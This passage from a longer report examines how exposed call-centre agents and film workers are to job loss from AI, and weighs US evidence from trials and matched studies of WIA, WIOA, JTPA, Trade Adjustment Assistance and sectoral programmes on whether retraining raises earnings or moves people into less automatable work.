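Customer service representatives appear in the paper's chart but not in its tables, which list only the 15 highest and 15 lowest scores among the most exposed occupations. Their score can be estimated from the average for their group, office and administrative support, which is 36. Nine occupations in the group have published scores, averaging 21 across 6.9 million workers, so the other 10.9 million workers must average about 45. Customer service representatives make up roughly a quarter of those 10.9 million, so 45 is a reasonable guess for them, though their actual score could be well above or below it.

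Call-centre agents are not among the 6.1 million, though they are often discussed together with clerical workers. Those 6.1 million all work in the ten exposed occupations with scores in the bottom quarter, which do not include customer service. Many agents are young, which probably raises their score. The index has no penalty for very young workforces, though some research finds that the youngest and oldest workers both lose most.

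The 6.1 million figure depends heavily on where the cutoff is set. Manning and Aguirre give 3.3 million, or 2.5 per cent of the workers covered, in the version of their paper published in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. General office clerks alone would change the figure by 2.5 million if their score rose from 22 to just above 25.

Workers in occupations more exposed to AI also tend to have more capacity to adapt, with a correlation of 0.502 across occupations. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) replaced the commercial density data with public figures and got a similar correlation of 0.474. This confirms the calculation, but neither project tested whether people in high-scoring occupations recovered faster after losing their jobs.

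### What a score of 100 means for film workers

Producers and directors score 100 and office support staff 36, but this gap may overstate how much better film workers would cope than call-centre agents. Producers and directors are the senior end of film, and the occupation also includes people in television news and theatre. Neither published list includes film editors, sound technicians or effects artists. Assistant editors and junior roto artists are unlikely to have as much in savings as directors.

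An example with invented numbers shows how the index can give film work a high score. Suppose call-centre agents have z-scores of −0.8 for savings, 0.3 for skills, 0 for density and 0.5 for age, because they are young. Their mean is 0. Suppose editors have 0.4 for savings, −0.2 for skills, 1.4 for density, because so many live in Los Angeles and New York, and 0.4 for age. Their mean is 0.5. Without density, the editors' mean falls to 0.2 and the agents' stays at 0, so more than half of the editors' lead comes from living in a big city.

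High job density helps a displaced editor in Los Angeles who is willing to do any job. It helps much less if the editor wants to stay in film, because density is measured across all jobs in the area, and Los Angeles would still be dense if all its studios closed. Most research on city size supports the weaker claim that displaced workers find work more easily in large labour markets. This is probably true of editors too, though the work may be in a different trade and pay less.

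The skills component has a similar weakness. It weights each possible destination by its employment, adjusted for projected growth, so an occupation with 2 million jobs that is due to shrink by 5 per cent still counts as 1.9 million. If a call-centre agent's skills match those of receptionists and office clerks, the index gives nearly full credit for those jobs, even though generative tools are changing them too. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index works best when a worker loses a job but related occupations remain stable. Film editing, effects and camera jobs depend on the same productions, so they tend to disappear together.

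The score also overstates how much savings help displaced workers. Savings let people pay the rent and search for longer, but one study found that severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened job searches without meaningfully raising later wages. The savings data come from 2022–2024 surveys, and film workers with few jobs since the 2023 strikes may have since spent much of what they had.

### Why the departures from film are hard to count

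Job counts such as Otis College's cannot show where the people who left California film work went or what they now earn. The Los Angeles count falls by one whether an editor moves to Atlanta, becomes an estate agent or is at home waiting for the next series.

Some Los Angeles film workers probably moved for work, since crews elsewhere were doing a growing share of it. But the rest of the country also lost film jobs, and a camera assistant with a mortgage or a partner's job in Los Angeles cannot easily move. Reports from China's short-drama industry describe only individual cases, such as actors who now play characters in theme parks.

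Project work can hide unemployment because people can lose much of their work without leaving the industry. Suppose 1,000 crew members in Los Angeles each used to work nine months a year, so 750 were on a payroll in an average month. The industry's payroll jobs in the county have fallen by 36.3 per cent from their peak, which would leave 478. Either 363 people could have left film while the other 637 still work nine months, or all 1,000 could have stayed and now work 5.7 months each, for 36 per cent less income. The payroll count is the same in both cases, but in the second nobody has been laid off in the usual sense.

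Unemployment figures miss much of this displacement. The American household survey counts people as unemployed only if they did no paid work in the survey week and had looked for work in the previous four weeks. An editor who spent one afternoon delivering food counts as employed. If she spends most of her working hours on deliveries, the survey records her as a driver. If she has no paid work and waits for her usual producers to ring without looking elsewhere, she counts as outside the labour force. Surveys of freelancers, like Bectu's in Britain, can find far more people without work, though people in difficulty may be more likely to answer.

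The method used in Pennsylvania would need changes to work for these freelancers. It classes workers as displaced when they leave a shrinking company after years of service, but an effects artist leaves a company at the end of every show and loses work through longer gaps between shows.

Researchers could measure that gap with California's quarterly pay records, which employers file for unemployment insurance. For everyone who earned most of their income from film in 2022, they could track total pay, the industry it came from and the number of quarters without pay. Comparing assistant editors and effects artists with drivers and caterers from the same productions would help separate the effect of AI tools from the fall in filming. The records would leave out people who moved to another state and freelancers who work as independent contractors.

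## Does retraining raise the earnings of people who lose their jobs?

Short government-funded courses have raised earnings modestly in the United States, mainly among poor adults, and have done less for people who lost a steady job. Programmes that train people for local employers who are hiring have produced larger gains in trials, as have some long courses. But the people who gained differed in important ways from laid-off call-centre agents and effects artists.

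Official success rates cannot show whether retraining raises earnings. Jacobs (2025) notes in the Brookings Institution article *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* that 70 per cent of people in the core WIOA programmes in 2023 had jobs in the second and fourth quarters after they left. Some of them would have found work without help, and the figure doesn't show how many.

### Why earnings recover without training

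People choose to apply for training, and a caseworker usually decides whether to pay for it, so trainees may differ from other unemployed people in ways that affect their later earnings. A call-centre agent who applies within a week of losing her job may be unusually determined, and would then probably have done well without a course. Another may apply only after months of rejections. US caseworkers also had a reason to pick people who would find work anyway, because the government judged training offices by how many of their clients found jobs.

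Earnings fall shortly before people enrol in retraining, often because they have lost a job or had their hours cut. Part of this drop is temporary, so their earnings would partly recover even without training. Economists call the drop the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in 1978. Anyone who compares trainees' pay after the course with their pay just before it counts this recovery as a result of the training.

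*Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?* (Andersson, Holzer and colleagues, 2024) followed displaced workers who signed up for help under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), the law that WIOA replaced. Some received training, and others only advice and help with their job search. The table shows average quarterly earnings in one of the study's two states, in 2020 dollars.

| When | Trained | Not trained |
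|---|---|---|
| Three years before signing up | $7,723 | $7,720 |
| One year before | $9,344 | $9,359 |
| Quarter before | $7,966 | $7,925 |
| Quarter of signing up | $4,802 | $4,634 |
| One year after | $5,680 | $6,603 |
| Three years after | $6,803 | $7,205 |

In the three years after they signed up, trainees' quarterly earnings rose by $2,001, or 42 per cent, while those of people who did not train rose by $2,571, or 55 per cent. The comparison suggests that training lowered earnings by $570 a quarter, although the trainees' figures alone would suggest a gain. Both groups were still earning about 25 per cent less than they had a year before they signed up.

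The groups in this state earned almost the same before they signed up, so comparing them is reasonable. In the other state, displaced workers who trained earned $899 a quarter more after three years than those who did not, but they had already earned $967 more three years before signing up. The later gap is therefore no evidence that the training worked.

Andersson and colleagues matched trainees in two states with untrained people of similar age, education, location and past earnings. In one state, displaced workers who trained earned less than their untrained matches throughout the three years. In the other, they earned less at first but slightly more later. Training did raise earnings in the WIA programme for adults in general, whose participants had earned less than half as much as the displaced workers before they signed up.

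Matching can only adjust for differences that appear in the records. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, used data from a randomised experiment to test simpler methods, including before-and-after comparisons, and found that their results were not credible. Recent changes in whether people were working or looking for work predicted enrolment better than changes in their earnings did, and adjusting for those changes in work and job search greatly reduced the error. A matched comparison is therefore more trustworthy than a before-and-after figure, but less so than a randomised trial.

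### What the first national trial found

The National JTPA Study was the first randomised test of an existing nationwide US government training programme. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 paid for training for poor adults and young people. Between late 1987 and 1989, researchers randomly divided 20,601 applicants in 16 areas into a group that could enrol and a control group barred from enrolling for 18 months. Those who enrolled received classroom courses, on-the-job training or help with finding work, typically for three to four months and at an average cost of about $2,400.

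The U.S. Department of Labor's *The National JTPA Study* (1993) found that after 18 months, women offered a place in the programme had earned $539 more than the control group, a statistically significant gain of 7.2 per cent. Men had earned $550 more, or 4.5 per cent, but that gain was not statistically significant. Young women gained nothing. Young men lost $854, and nearly all of that loss was among those who had been arrested before.

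These figures average over everyone who was offered a place, including people who never enrolled. About 65 per cent of the women offered a place enrolled, as did 3 per cent of the control group despite the ban. The offer therefore raised enrolment by 62 percentage points, and dividing $539 by 0.62 gives a gain of about $870 for each woman who enrolled because of it. The Department of Labor's figure is $873. *Young Dropouts Benefit Little From J.T.P.A., Study Finds* (Olson, 1994) reports that, after 30 months, men and women who had taken part had earned over $1,500 more than they otherwise would have.

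GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, then used Social Security records to follow the same people for five years. Its *Job Training Partnership Act* (1996) found earnings gains of $300 to $600 a year for women, statistically significant in each of the first four years, and $300 to $500 a year for men, significant in the first three. By the fifth year neither gain was significant, and young people showed no significant gain in any year.

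Adults offered JTPA training had statistically significant gains in earnings or employment in the earlier years, but young people did not, and neither group did in the fifth year. Jacobs writes that participants saw no statistically significant improvement in either, which is wrong for adults in the earlier years. The data also don't establish Jacobs's claim that any gains were generally short-lived. In the fifth year, women who had been offered training earned about $6,600 and the control group about $6,200. That gap was as large as before, but the estimate had become too imprecise for the auditors to rule out chance.

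The JTPA training programme was probably worth its cost for adults. By a rough calculation from GAO's figures, a woman who enrolled gained between $2,600 and $4,500 over five years. *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (Bloom, Orr and colleagues, 1997) also concluded that the benefits exceeded the costs for adults but not for young people. Still, a few hundred dollars a year is far less than a displaced worker typically loses. The trial tested people who had earned very little, so it is weak evidence about someone who has worked at an insurer for 15 years.

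### The trial of WIA training

The WIA trial did include displaced workers, alongside low-income adults. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* describes how researchers chose 28 local areas, almost all at random, and enrolled more than 35,000 people between late 2011 and spring 2013. They assigned each person to one of three groups:

- **Full service:** people could get everything, including training paid for by WIA.
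- **Counselling without training:** people could see staff individually and have their skills assessed, but WIA would not pay for training for 15 months.
- **Basic service:** people could use only the services open to everybody, such as computers and job listings.

Over 30 months, people with access to training under the US Workforce Investment Act earned no more than people who had only counselling. They earned slightly less while many were studying, then caught up. Mathematica calculated that the training cost both participants and taxpayers more than it brought in during the follow-up, mainly because of the wages people gave up while they studied.

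The trial was a weak test of training, though, because many people in the other groups found a course elsewhere. In the full-service group, 50 per cent enrolled in some kind of training, compared with 41 per cent of those who had only counselling. If training raised earnings by $1,000 a quarter for each person who would not otherwise have trained, that nine-point gap would make the groups' average earnings differ by only $90, or roughly 2.5 per cent. Random variation in earnings could easily hide a difference that small, even if individual trainees gained a lot.

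The trial also took place in a bad period for training. Unemployment averaged about 8 per cent in 2012, funding was at its lowest for more than a decade, and many areas ran out of training money. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) say in Mathematica's report that a stronger economy or more funding might have changed the findings. Either change is less likely to have affected how often people found work in the occupation they had trained for. Only 41 per cent of people in the full-service group who took a course for a specific occupation did so.

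Counselling raised earnings more than training did. People who could see a counsellor earned between $3,300 and $7,100 more over about three years than those with only basic service. The lower figure comes from official wage records. The higher one comes from a survey, which also covers self-employment but depends on people's memories and on who replied. Even the lower gain is surprisingly large for an average of 27 extra minutes with staff. Counsellors may have steered people towards better courses, since the people they advised were more likely to finish with a certificate. For a call-centre agent who has just lost her job, an hour with a good adviser may therefore be a better first step than a course.

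### Two opposite answers on Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is a closer match for workers displaced by AI because it was designed for people who had lost established jobs. The US programme paid for training and extended unemployment benefits for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It also offered some older workers wage insurance, which tops up their pay if they take a worse-paid job.

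*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) matched participants with similar laid-off workers outside the programme. Participants were much less likely to have a job in the first two years, when many were studying. According to Jacobs, four years after losing their jobs they still worked less and earned slightly less than the comparison group.

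Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, compared workers differently and reached the opposite conclusion. A group of laid-off workers had to petition the Department of Labor, where an investigator decided whether foreign trade had caused the layoffs. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, and cases were assigned to them almost at random.

Suppose two investigators handle similar petitions, but the strict one approves 50 per cent and the lenient one 70 per cent. Workers whose cases go to the lenient investigator earn $10,000 more on average over the next ten years. If investigators affect workers' earnings only by approving or rejecting petitions, the extra approvals must explain the difference. Only 20 in every 100 workers received those extra approvals, so they must have gained $50,000 each on average.

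Hyman estimated that workers approved for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme that funds retraining for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, earned about $50,000 more over ten years than rejected applicants. Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in wages while they trained, then earned more than rejected workers, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade.

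Part of the disagreement comes from who enrols. A laid-off machinist who gets a good job offer in the first month has no reason to start a two-year course, so people without offers are more likely to enrol. Records of age, education and past pay don't show who had an offer, so comparing participants with non-participants matched on those records can make the programme look less effective than it is. Hyman avoided this problem because approval covered a whole group of workers, whatever their individual prospects.

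The length of the follow-up also matters, because someone who spends two years in training has only about two years of work by the fourth year, which is not long enough to recover the lost wages. Hyman's result applies most directly to borderline petitions that a stricter investigator would have rejected, and workers in clear-cut cases may respond differently. Even so, his method is the more convincing of the two, and his result suggests that substantial retraining can pay off for displaced workers who have enough income to live on while they study.

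### Programmes that train for local employers

Sector programmes train people for jobs in one industry, with advice from local employers who need staff. They usually test applicants' basic skills and motivation, teach them for a recognised certificate, help with problems such as childcare and introduce them to employers. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of these programmes and found that earnings rose by just over 10 to more than 30 per cent after training, mostly because people moved into better-paid industries and occupations.

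Roder and Elliott (2019) followed about 400 people in a trial of Project QUEST, a programme in San Antonio that trained mainly for health care, and found that participants still earned more than the control group after nine years. In the WorkAdvance trial, results varied among the four training providers, with the largest earnings gains at Per Scholas, a New York organisation that prepares people for IT support jobs. Andersson and colleagues note that sector programmes have beaten ordinary WIA training in some trials but not all, and that the programmes tested were small.

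The results are hard to apply to everyone who loses a job because the WorkAdvance providers accepted only roughly one applicant in five. Researchers assigned people at random after this screening, so the gains are real for the people who passed it. But if a programme raised the earnings of those it accepted by 20 per cent and could do nothing for the other four in five, opening it to all applicants would raise average earnings by only 4 per cent, at five times the cost.

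Most participants also started from very low pay. WorkAdvance raised earnings in the second year by about $1,900, or 14 per cent, so people without the programme were earning about $14,000 a year. The average American call-centre agent earns more than twice that. On the earlier estimate, a young agent who loses her job earns about $4,700 a year less over the next five years, and a gain of $1,900 would make up two fifths of that loss.

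Sector programmes suit compositors less well than call-centre agents. These programmes raise pay mainly by giving people their first qualification for skilled work, but a compositor already has years of specialised skill, which a new employer may not value. She would compete for beginners' jobs with much younger people. An agent who retrains for IT support already knows how to calm customers and diagnose problems over the phone.

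Both also depend on local employers who are hiring. A programme that places 50 people a year can find enough of them, but one that had to place thousands of agents from a single city might not. Jacobs adds that these programmes may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

### Who gains, and when

There are few trials, so the wider literature is useful for finding patterns. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined more than 200 studies of programmes for jobseekers in many countries. The average effect on employment was close to zero in the first year after a programme and became clearly positive after two or three years. The effects of training grew more over time than those of help with job search. Most of the studies did not assign people at random, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact size of the effects.

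An evaluation that stops after a year tends to make training look worse than it is. In the second state that Andersson and colleagues studied, displaced workers who trained earned about $1,550 less in the first quarter after signing up than those who did not train, and did not earn more until the seventh.

Card and colleagues found larger gains for women and for people who had been out of work a long time, and smaller ones for young people and older workers. The JTPA study found the same pattern for women and young people. These results are mildly encouraging for customer service, where most American workers are women, but discouraging for school-leavers who would have started work in a call centre.

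The state of the job market matters too, but researchers disagree about whether retraining works better when jobs are scarce or plentiful. Card and colleagues found that programmes do better in recessions. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, however, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) found that the gains from WIOA came mainly from the recent years when employers were short of staff. They suggest that a certificate counts for more when employers have to consider people they would usually turn down. If that is right, training will help least when many employers are cutting staff at once.

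### Longer courses

Most WIA trainees who finished a course did so in about five months. Longer study has produced larger gains for some displaced workers. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, who measured the losses of the Pennsylvania workers, estimated in 2005 that a year of community college in Washington State raised displaced workers' long-term earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women. Technical, maths and science courses accounted for most of the gain, while other courses brought little or none. These students chose to enrol, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers adjusted for that choice.

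The best evidence on full degrees comes from Denmark. *Changing Tracks*, by Humlum, Munch and Plato, studies workers whose injuries at work left them unable to do their old jobs. Some had vocational qualifications that allowed them to enter a bachelor's programme, while others with similar injuries did not. Comparing the two groups let the researchers separate the effect of the degree from the traits that lead people to study. Higher education moved injured workers from disability benefits into full-time work, and those who retrained went on to earn about 25 per cent more than before their injuries. The researchers calculated that public support for these students paid for itself several times over.

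Injured workers are like people displaced by AI in that neither group can go back to the old job. But a degree can move an injured builder into construction management, where his injury matters less and he still uses what he knows about buildings. Editors and call-centre agents already do office work, and AI tools are changing much of it. They would need to find a degree that uses their experience without leading to another job the tools can do.

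Danish students also pay no tuition and can get public income support, whereas an American agent would have to pay for tuition and living expenses herself. Suppose she earned $34,400 a year, and could earn about $29,000 a year on average over the next three years if she took another job straight away. A three-year degree would cost her $87,000 in lost wages, even without tuition. If she then earned 25 per cent more than in her old job, she would make about $43,000 a year, compared with $31,000 without the degree. She would need more than seven years of work after the degree to recover the lost wages, so she would come out ahead about ten years after losing her job. That would leave her decades to benefit if she lost her job at 25, but she would probably retire first if she lost it at 58.

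## Does retraining move people out of work that AI can do?

A call-centre agent who trains as a medical secretary may earn more, but AI tools can do much of that job too. Retraining protects her for longer if it takes her into work that the tools do badly. Two studies of WIOA tested whether it does. Hyman and colleagues found that people from jobs highly exposed to AI gained a lot from training, especially if they moved to less exposed work. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) concluded that the programme rarely moves people into work that is harder to automate. Both findings can be true, because only a small minority of the people who use WIOA get any training.

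### What people from exposed jobs gained

In the 2025 version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues started from about 1.67 million periods of government-funded training between 2012 and 2023. They matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only help with a job search. The two had to have left the programme in the same year, come from the same broad group of occupations and held jobs with similar exposure to AI. From those who qualified, the researchers picked the person closest in age, sex, education, location and receipt of benefits. They did not match on past pay, but trainees and their matches had earned within $100 a quarter of each other before the programme. That makes the comparison more believable, though the records don't measure how determined each person was to find work.

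The researchers measured exposure with scores from people who had rated, from 1 to 5, how well machine learning could do each occupation's tasks. They called an occupation highly exposed if its score was above the median. Most scores are close to 3.5, so occupations just above and just below the median hardly differ, but the results were similar when the researchers used other cutoffs.

| Trainees | Pay per quarter before | Gain per quarter over matches | Gain as share of earlier pay |
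|---|---|---|---|
| Came from more exposed jobs | $10,949 | $1,466 | 13% |
| Came from less exposed jobs | $9,680 | $1,945 | 20% |
| Aimed at more exposed jobs | $11,530 | $1,039 | 9% |
| Aimed at less exposed jobs | $9,340 | $2,272 | 24% |

The gain of $1,466 a quarter is in 2010 dollars and is worth roughly $2,200 today. A gain of 13 per cent is large for a government course, and the randomised trial of WIA training found none. Part of the difference may arise because Hyman and colleagues compare pay only after people leave the programme, and trainees stayed enrolled for 1.9 quarters longer than the people they were matched with. A trainee who earned nothing in that extra time would lose about $20,800, and would need three and a half years of the higher pay to recover it. Three in ten trainees from exposed jobs had some work when they enrolled, so the usual loss is lower.

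### Aiming at AI-intensive work or away from it

A call-centre agent choosing a course must decide whether to train for another job that uses AI heavily or for one that AI hardly affects. Hyman and colleagues could compare these choices because the records list each trainee's target occupation. They report that people who aimed at AI-intensive work gained 29 per cent less than peers from AI-exposed jobs who took more general training.

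That figure compares the $1,039 gained by everyone who aimed at exposed work, whatever job they came from, with the $1,466 gained by everyone who came from exposed work, whatever they aimed at. An agent who trained as a bookkeeper would belong to both groups. For an agent choosing a course, the more direct comparison is with people who aimed at less exposed jobs. They gained $2,272, and people who aimed at exposed work gained 54 per cent less. However, the people who aimed at exposed work had earned about $2,200 a quarter more to begin with, so the two groups differed in more than their choice of course. The paper doesn't break down the gains of agents, or of other people from exposed jobs, by the kind of work they aimed at.

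In a later version, which uses 1.9 million periods of training and data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that earnings gains for people from highly exposed jobs rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–24. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to new courses in skills that complement AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an employment gap among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. A 40-year-old who retrains for one of these occupations may face a similar gap, because she is a beginner there and employers may treat her as one.

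There are also reasons not to steer every trainee towards less exposed jobs. High exposure does not always lead to job losses, and people who aimed at exposed jobs still earned more than the similar workers they were matched with. Less exposed jobs often involve driving or lifting, which some older agents cannot do, and many pay badly. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate by the economist David Deming that about 40 per cent of trainees end up in low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant. In Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?*, Karen Ni, who worked on the study with Hyman, recommended less exposed jobs only cautiously and said that the results for lower-income trainees would not apply to everybody. For most call-centre agents the evidence favours a less exposed job that pays decently. An exposed job makes more sense for someone who already has an employer willing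 to hire them.

### How the AI Retrainability Index works

Hyman and colleagues also ranked occupations by what they call the AI Retrainability Index. A high score goes to occupations whose workers move into more AI-intensive jobs and earn more there. The calculation uses two numbers for each move:

- **E** is the change in exposure between the trainee's old and new jobs, minus the same change for the matched person.
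- **M** is the trainee's pay growth compared with the match's, rescaled so that the worst result in the data is 0 and the best is 1.

Each move scores E × M, and an occupation's index combines the scores of all moves out of it. Suppose a paralegal's new job is half a standard deviation more exposed than her old one, her match's exposure does not change, and M is 0.6. Her move scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

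When exposure falls, the formula oddly gives a worse score to workers whose pay rises more. Suppose a call-centre agent becomes a truck driver, and his exposure falls by two standard deviations more than his match's. If his pay rises a lot and M is 0.9, he scores −1.8. If his pay hardly rises and M is 0.3, he scores −0.6.

Only three of the 23 broad groups of occupations had a positive index: legal work, computing and mathematics, and the group that covers arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. Office and administrative support came 22nd. Customer service representatives were the largest occupation in that group, and their new jobs were typically physical ones such as truck driver and mover. The group's low rank is not evidence that training failed, because an agent may need to leave exposed work after a voice bot takes over their calls.

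The high rank for media is not reassuring for film workers, for the same reason. The rank means that trainees from this group tended to move into better-paid jobs that were more exposed to AI. Paralegals, from the top-ranked group, often became insurance claims clerks, a job that Hyman and colleagues presume machines can do. The researchers published no similar breakdown for media, a group that includes athletes, designers and interpreters as well as film editors.

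Hyman and colleagues also estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of occupations are "AI retrainable". An occupation counted if its average trainee did at least as well as the match on both pay and exposure, even if they did no better on either. Among occupations that were highly exposed to begin with, the share was 21 to 23 per cent.

### Twenty-three million records, little movement

Jacobs and Canedy studied everyone who took part in WIOA between 2017 and 2023 and had left the programme, which came to about 23 million periods of participation. Only 4.5 per cent of these included formal training. The rest brought lighter help, such as job matching and career advice. The researchers gave each person a score:

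score = 0.5 × pay − 0.25 × routine mental work − 0.25 × routine manual work

Each term in the score is the change from the old job to the new one, on a scale from −1 to 1. If someone's pay rises by 0.2 and both kinds of routine work fall by 0.1, the score is 0.15. Routine tasks follow fixed steps, which is why computers and industrial machines took over so many of them in earlier decades.

The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. Among people with good enough records, 27 per cent went back to the same occupation and 45 per cent to the same industry. Trainees did only slightly better, with 61 per cent scoring above zero, compared with 58 per cent of everyone else.

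Nearly all of the trainees' advantage came from pay. Their new jobs were slightly more routine than their old ones, although Jacobs and Canedy describe the change in routine work as a small improvement. Trainees' average changes were 0.17 for pay, 0.02 for routine mental work and 0.06 for routine manual work. The paper's formula turns these into the published average score of about 0.06 only if increases in routine work lower the score.

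Even the pay gain may have little to do with the courses. Trainees had earned roughly half as much as other participants, and people whose pay has just dipped tend to recover without help. Jacobs and Canedy therefore added a matched comparison, in which trainees scored 0.009 lower than similar people who did not train. They advise caution about this result because so few untrained people resembled the trainees that the researchers had to match many of them more than once.

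The negative result doesn't necessarily mean lower pay. Before matching, extra routine work lowered trainees' average score by about 0.015 more than it lowered other participants', which is larger than the entire negative result of 0.009. A former call-centre agent who now lifts patients or drives a truck may earn more and still lose points because the new job involves routine manual work.

### Apprenticeships

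Registered apprentices, who are paid by an employer while they learn, had better results. In the matched comparison, they scored 0.038 higher than similar non-apprentices. Before matching, 71 per cent of them had a positive score, the same share as for courses designed with a particular employer. Only a job-readiness course did better, and it had fewer than 60 usable records.

Apprentices were more likely to gain, but their average score of 0.05 was slightly below the 0.06 for all trainees, and their new jobs were on average as routine as their old ones. They also differed from other participants before they started. Their average age was 28, compared with nearly 37 for the others, and more of them already had a job. The matched comparison covers only 1,483 apprentices and could not remove all of these differences. Apprenticeships are a promising way to raise pay, but these records show no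 sign that they move people into work that is harder to automate.

### Why the two studies differ

| | Hyman and colleagues, 2025 version | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | Trainees | All participants, of whom 4.5% trained |
| Comparison group | Matched people who got only job-search help | None in the main analysis |
| What makes a job risky | Tasks suited to machine learning | Routine tasks |
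| Records used | 108,215 of 1.67 million | About 230,000 of 23 million |
| Follow-up after leaving | Three quarters | Up to four quarters |

The choice of risk measure matters most for people who leave call centres. An agent might become a truck driver for slightly more pay, with less routine mental work and an equal increase in routine manual work. Those two changes cancel out in Jacobs and Canedy's score, which records only the small pay gain. The AI Retrainability Index gives the move a negative score because exposure fell. In the later version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues treat such moves as the main reason that training paid off.

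Jacobs and Canedy measured routine work instead of exposure to AI because AI had hardly affected jobs before 2023, and because exposure does not show whether a tool helps a worker or replaces her. They also argue that exposed jobs are concentrated in well-paid sectors where WIOA rarely places people. That argument holds better for the jobs people move into than for the jobs they leave, because Hyman and colleagues found that trainees came most often from the most exposed fifth of occupations, such as customer service and cashier work. The routine measure can miss the newer threat from AI. By that measure, a warehouse packer who retrained as an illustrator in 2022 would count as a success, although image generators were just starting to compete with illustrators.

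The studies also cover people with very different earnings. Hyman and colleagues' trainees had earned about $10,300 a quarter before the programme. Jacobs and Canedy report that trainees in 2023 had earned about half as much as other participants, a gap of $2,592, which implies earnings of roughly $2,600. Both studies use 2010 dollars. Hyman and colleagues included only people with earnings in all six quarters they observed, which excludes many of the poorest, while Jacobs and Canedy included programmes for teenagers. Hyman and colleagues found nearly the same gains when they added people who had quarters without earnings, but people who stayed unemployed may still be missing because they have no occupation to record.

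Missing occupation codes limit both studies. Local offices decide whether to report them, and in the 2025 version of Hyman and colleagues' paper only 22 per cent of training periods had them. Trainees with and without codes were similar in age, sex and education, but that comparison does not cover how they fared afterwards. Missing codes can affect the results. When Jacobs and Canedy used people's industries instead of their occupations, they could score nearly half of all records, and the share of untrained participants with a positive score fell from 58 to 48 per cent. Among all participants in California, the share fell from 67 to 43 per cent.

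Despite these differences, the evidence supports the conclusion that training can move people out of exposed work, but WIOA seldom does. After training, 16 per cent of the trainees in Jacobs and Canedy's records were heavy-truck drivers and 10 per cent were registered or practical nurses. Customer service was the most common occupation before training, and its share fell only from 4.2 to 3.2 per cent, because some trainees stayed in it or moved into it. Brookings also names health care and transport as the main fields that trainees enter. Most participants never train, so even a course that worked for everyone who took it would move few people. The size of the gain is much less certain, because the two matched comparisons have conflicting results and neither follows people for more than a year.

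### Why a shortage of workers matters

Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains from retraining in the most recent years, when American employers were shortest of staff. Suppose a haulage company has ten vacancies and 30 licensed applicants. It can insist on two years' experience, so a former call-centre agent with a new licence gains nothing from her course. If only eight people apply, the company hires her, and she probably earns more than a similar agent who looked for work without getting a licence.

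Jacobs and Canedy's yearly figures seem to contradict this, but about 95 per cent of the participants they cover did not train. The share with a positive score fell from 65 per cent in the 2020 programme year to 50 per cent in 2022 and 48 per cent in 2023. The score compares each person's pay, adjusted for inflation, with their own earlier pay. Prices rose fast in 2022, so scores could fall even if trainees' advantage over people who only searched for work grew. Programme years also start in July, so many people counted under 2022 were looking for work in 2023 or later, when employers had fewer vacancies.

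In the later version of Hyman and colleagues' paper, gains for trainees from exposed jobs more than tripled over the period, while gains for those from less exposed jobs were high throughout. A general shortage of staff should have raised both, so there is reason to doubt that the shortage explains everything. A shortage in particular occupations, such as driving and nursing, fits the figures better, because it would give people from exposed jobs better jobs to move into.

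For a former call-centre agent, demand in the occupation she trains for matters more than the state of the whole job market. Call centres can cut staff while hospitals badly need workers. But the $2,900 gain dates from years when she would have had little competition for an entry-level job, so she may gain less now.

### What is missing for video and voice

Neither study measured what retraining does for people who lost work to generative video or synthetic voices. One study's data end in 2023 and the other's in 2024, before film and short-drama producers used the tools widely. The records also don't show why people lost their jobs. Ni told Harvard Gazette that the cause could be anything, such as a regional office closing.

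Many film freelancers are also missing from the results, because the earnings data come from state payroll records. Hyman and colleagues' main sample leaves out even effects artists on a payroll if they went one quarter without pay between shows, so the film workers who remain probably had steadier jobs than most.

The risk measures also fit film poorly. Raters produced the main exposure scores in 2017, years before a model could generate a usable shot. Routine-task scores cover whole occupations, so they have the same weakness as a single exposure score for all special effects artists and animators.

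Both studies also cover little of the training that employers provide. Just over a third of service firms that use AI had retrained workers because of it, according to a survey reported in Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Such training may save a call-centre agent's job by teaching her to supervise a chatbot, but it keeps her in work exposed to AI.

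A California project led by Hyman and the economist Till von Wachter may provide better evidence, but the researchers have not yet published results. They will compare trainees' employment and earnings before and after their courses and check whether their next jobs are in occupations or industries that use AI, according to California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work*.

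## Are there enough new jobs to retrain for?

The American economy as a whole probably has enough jobs for displaced call-centre and film workers, but few of these are new jobs working with AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will grow by 5.9 million between 2025 and 2035, or about 590,000 a year, assuming that technology changes work no faster than in the past. Health care is growing so fast that the number of medical secretaries and assistants is rising quickly, even though theirs is one of the 18 occupations that the bureau expects AI to affect. Employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6 per cent in the latest year, according to the Daily Herald. Employers usually want experienced people for the new AI-related jobs.

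### Training places and lost jobs

WIOA and the law it replaced paid for about 1.67 million periods of job training from 2012 through 2023, or about 139,000 a year across all occupations. The United States lost about 130,000 customer service jobs in the year to May 2025. If one person had taken a course for each of those jobs, they would have filled 94 per cent of the places funded in an average year.

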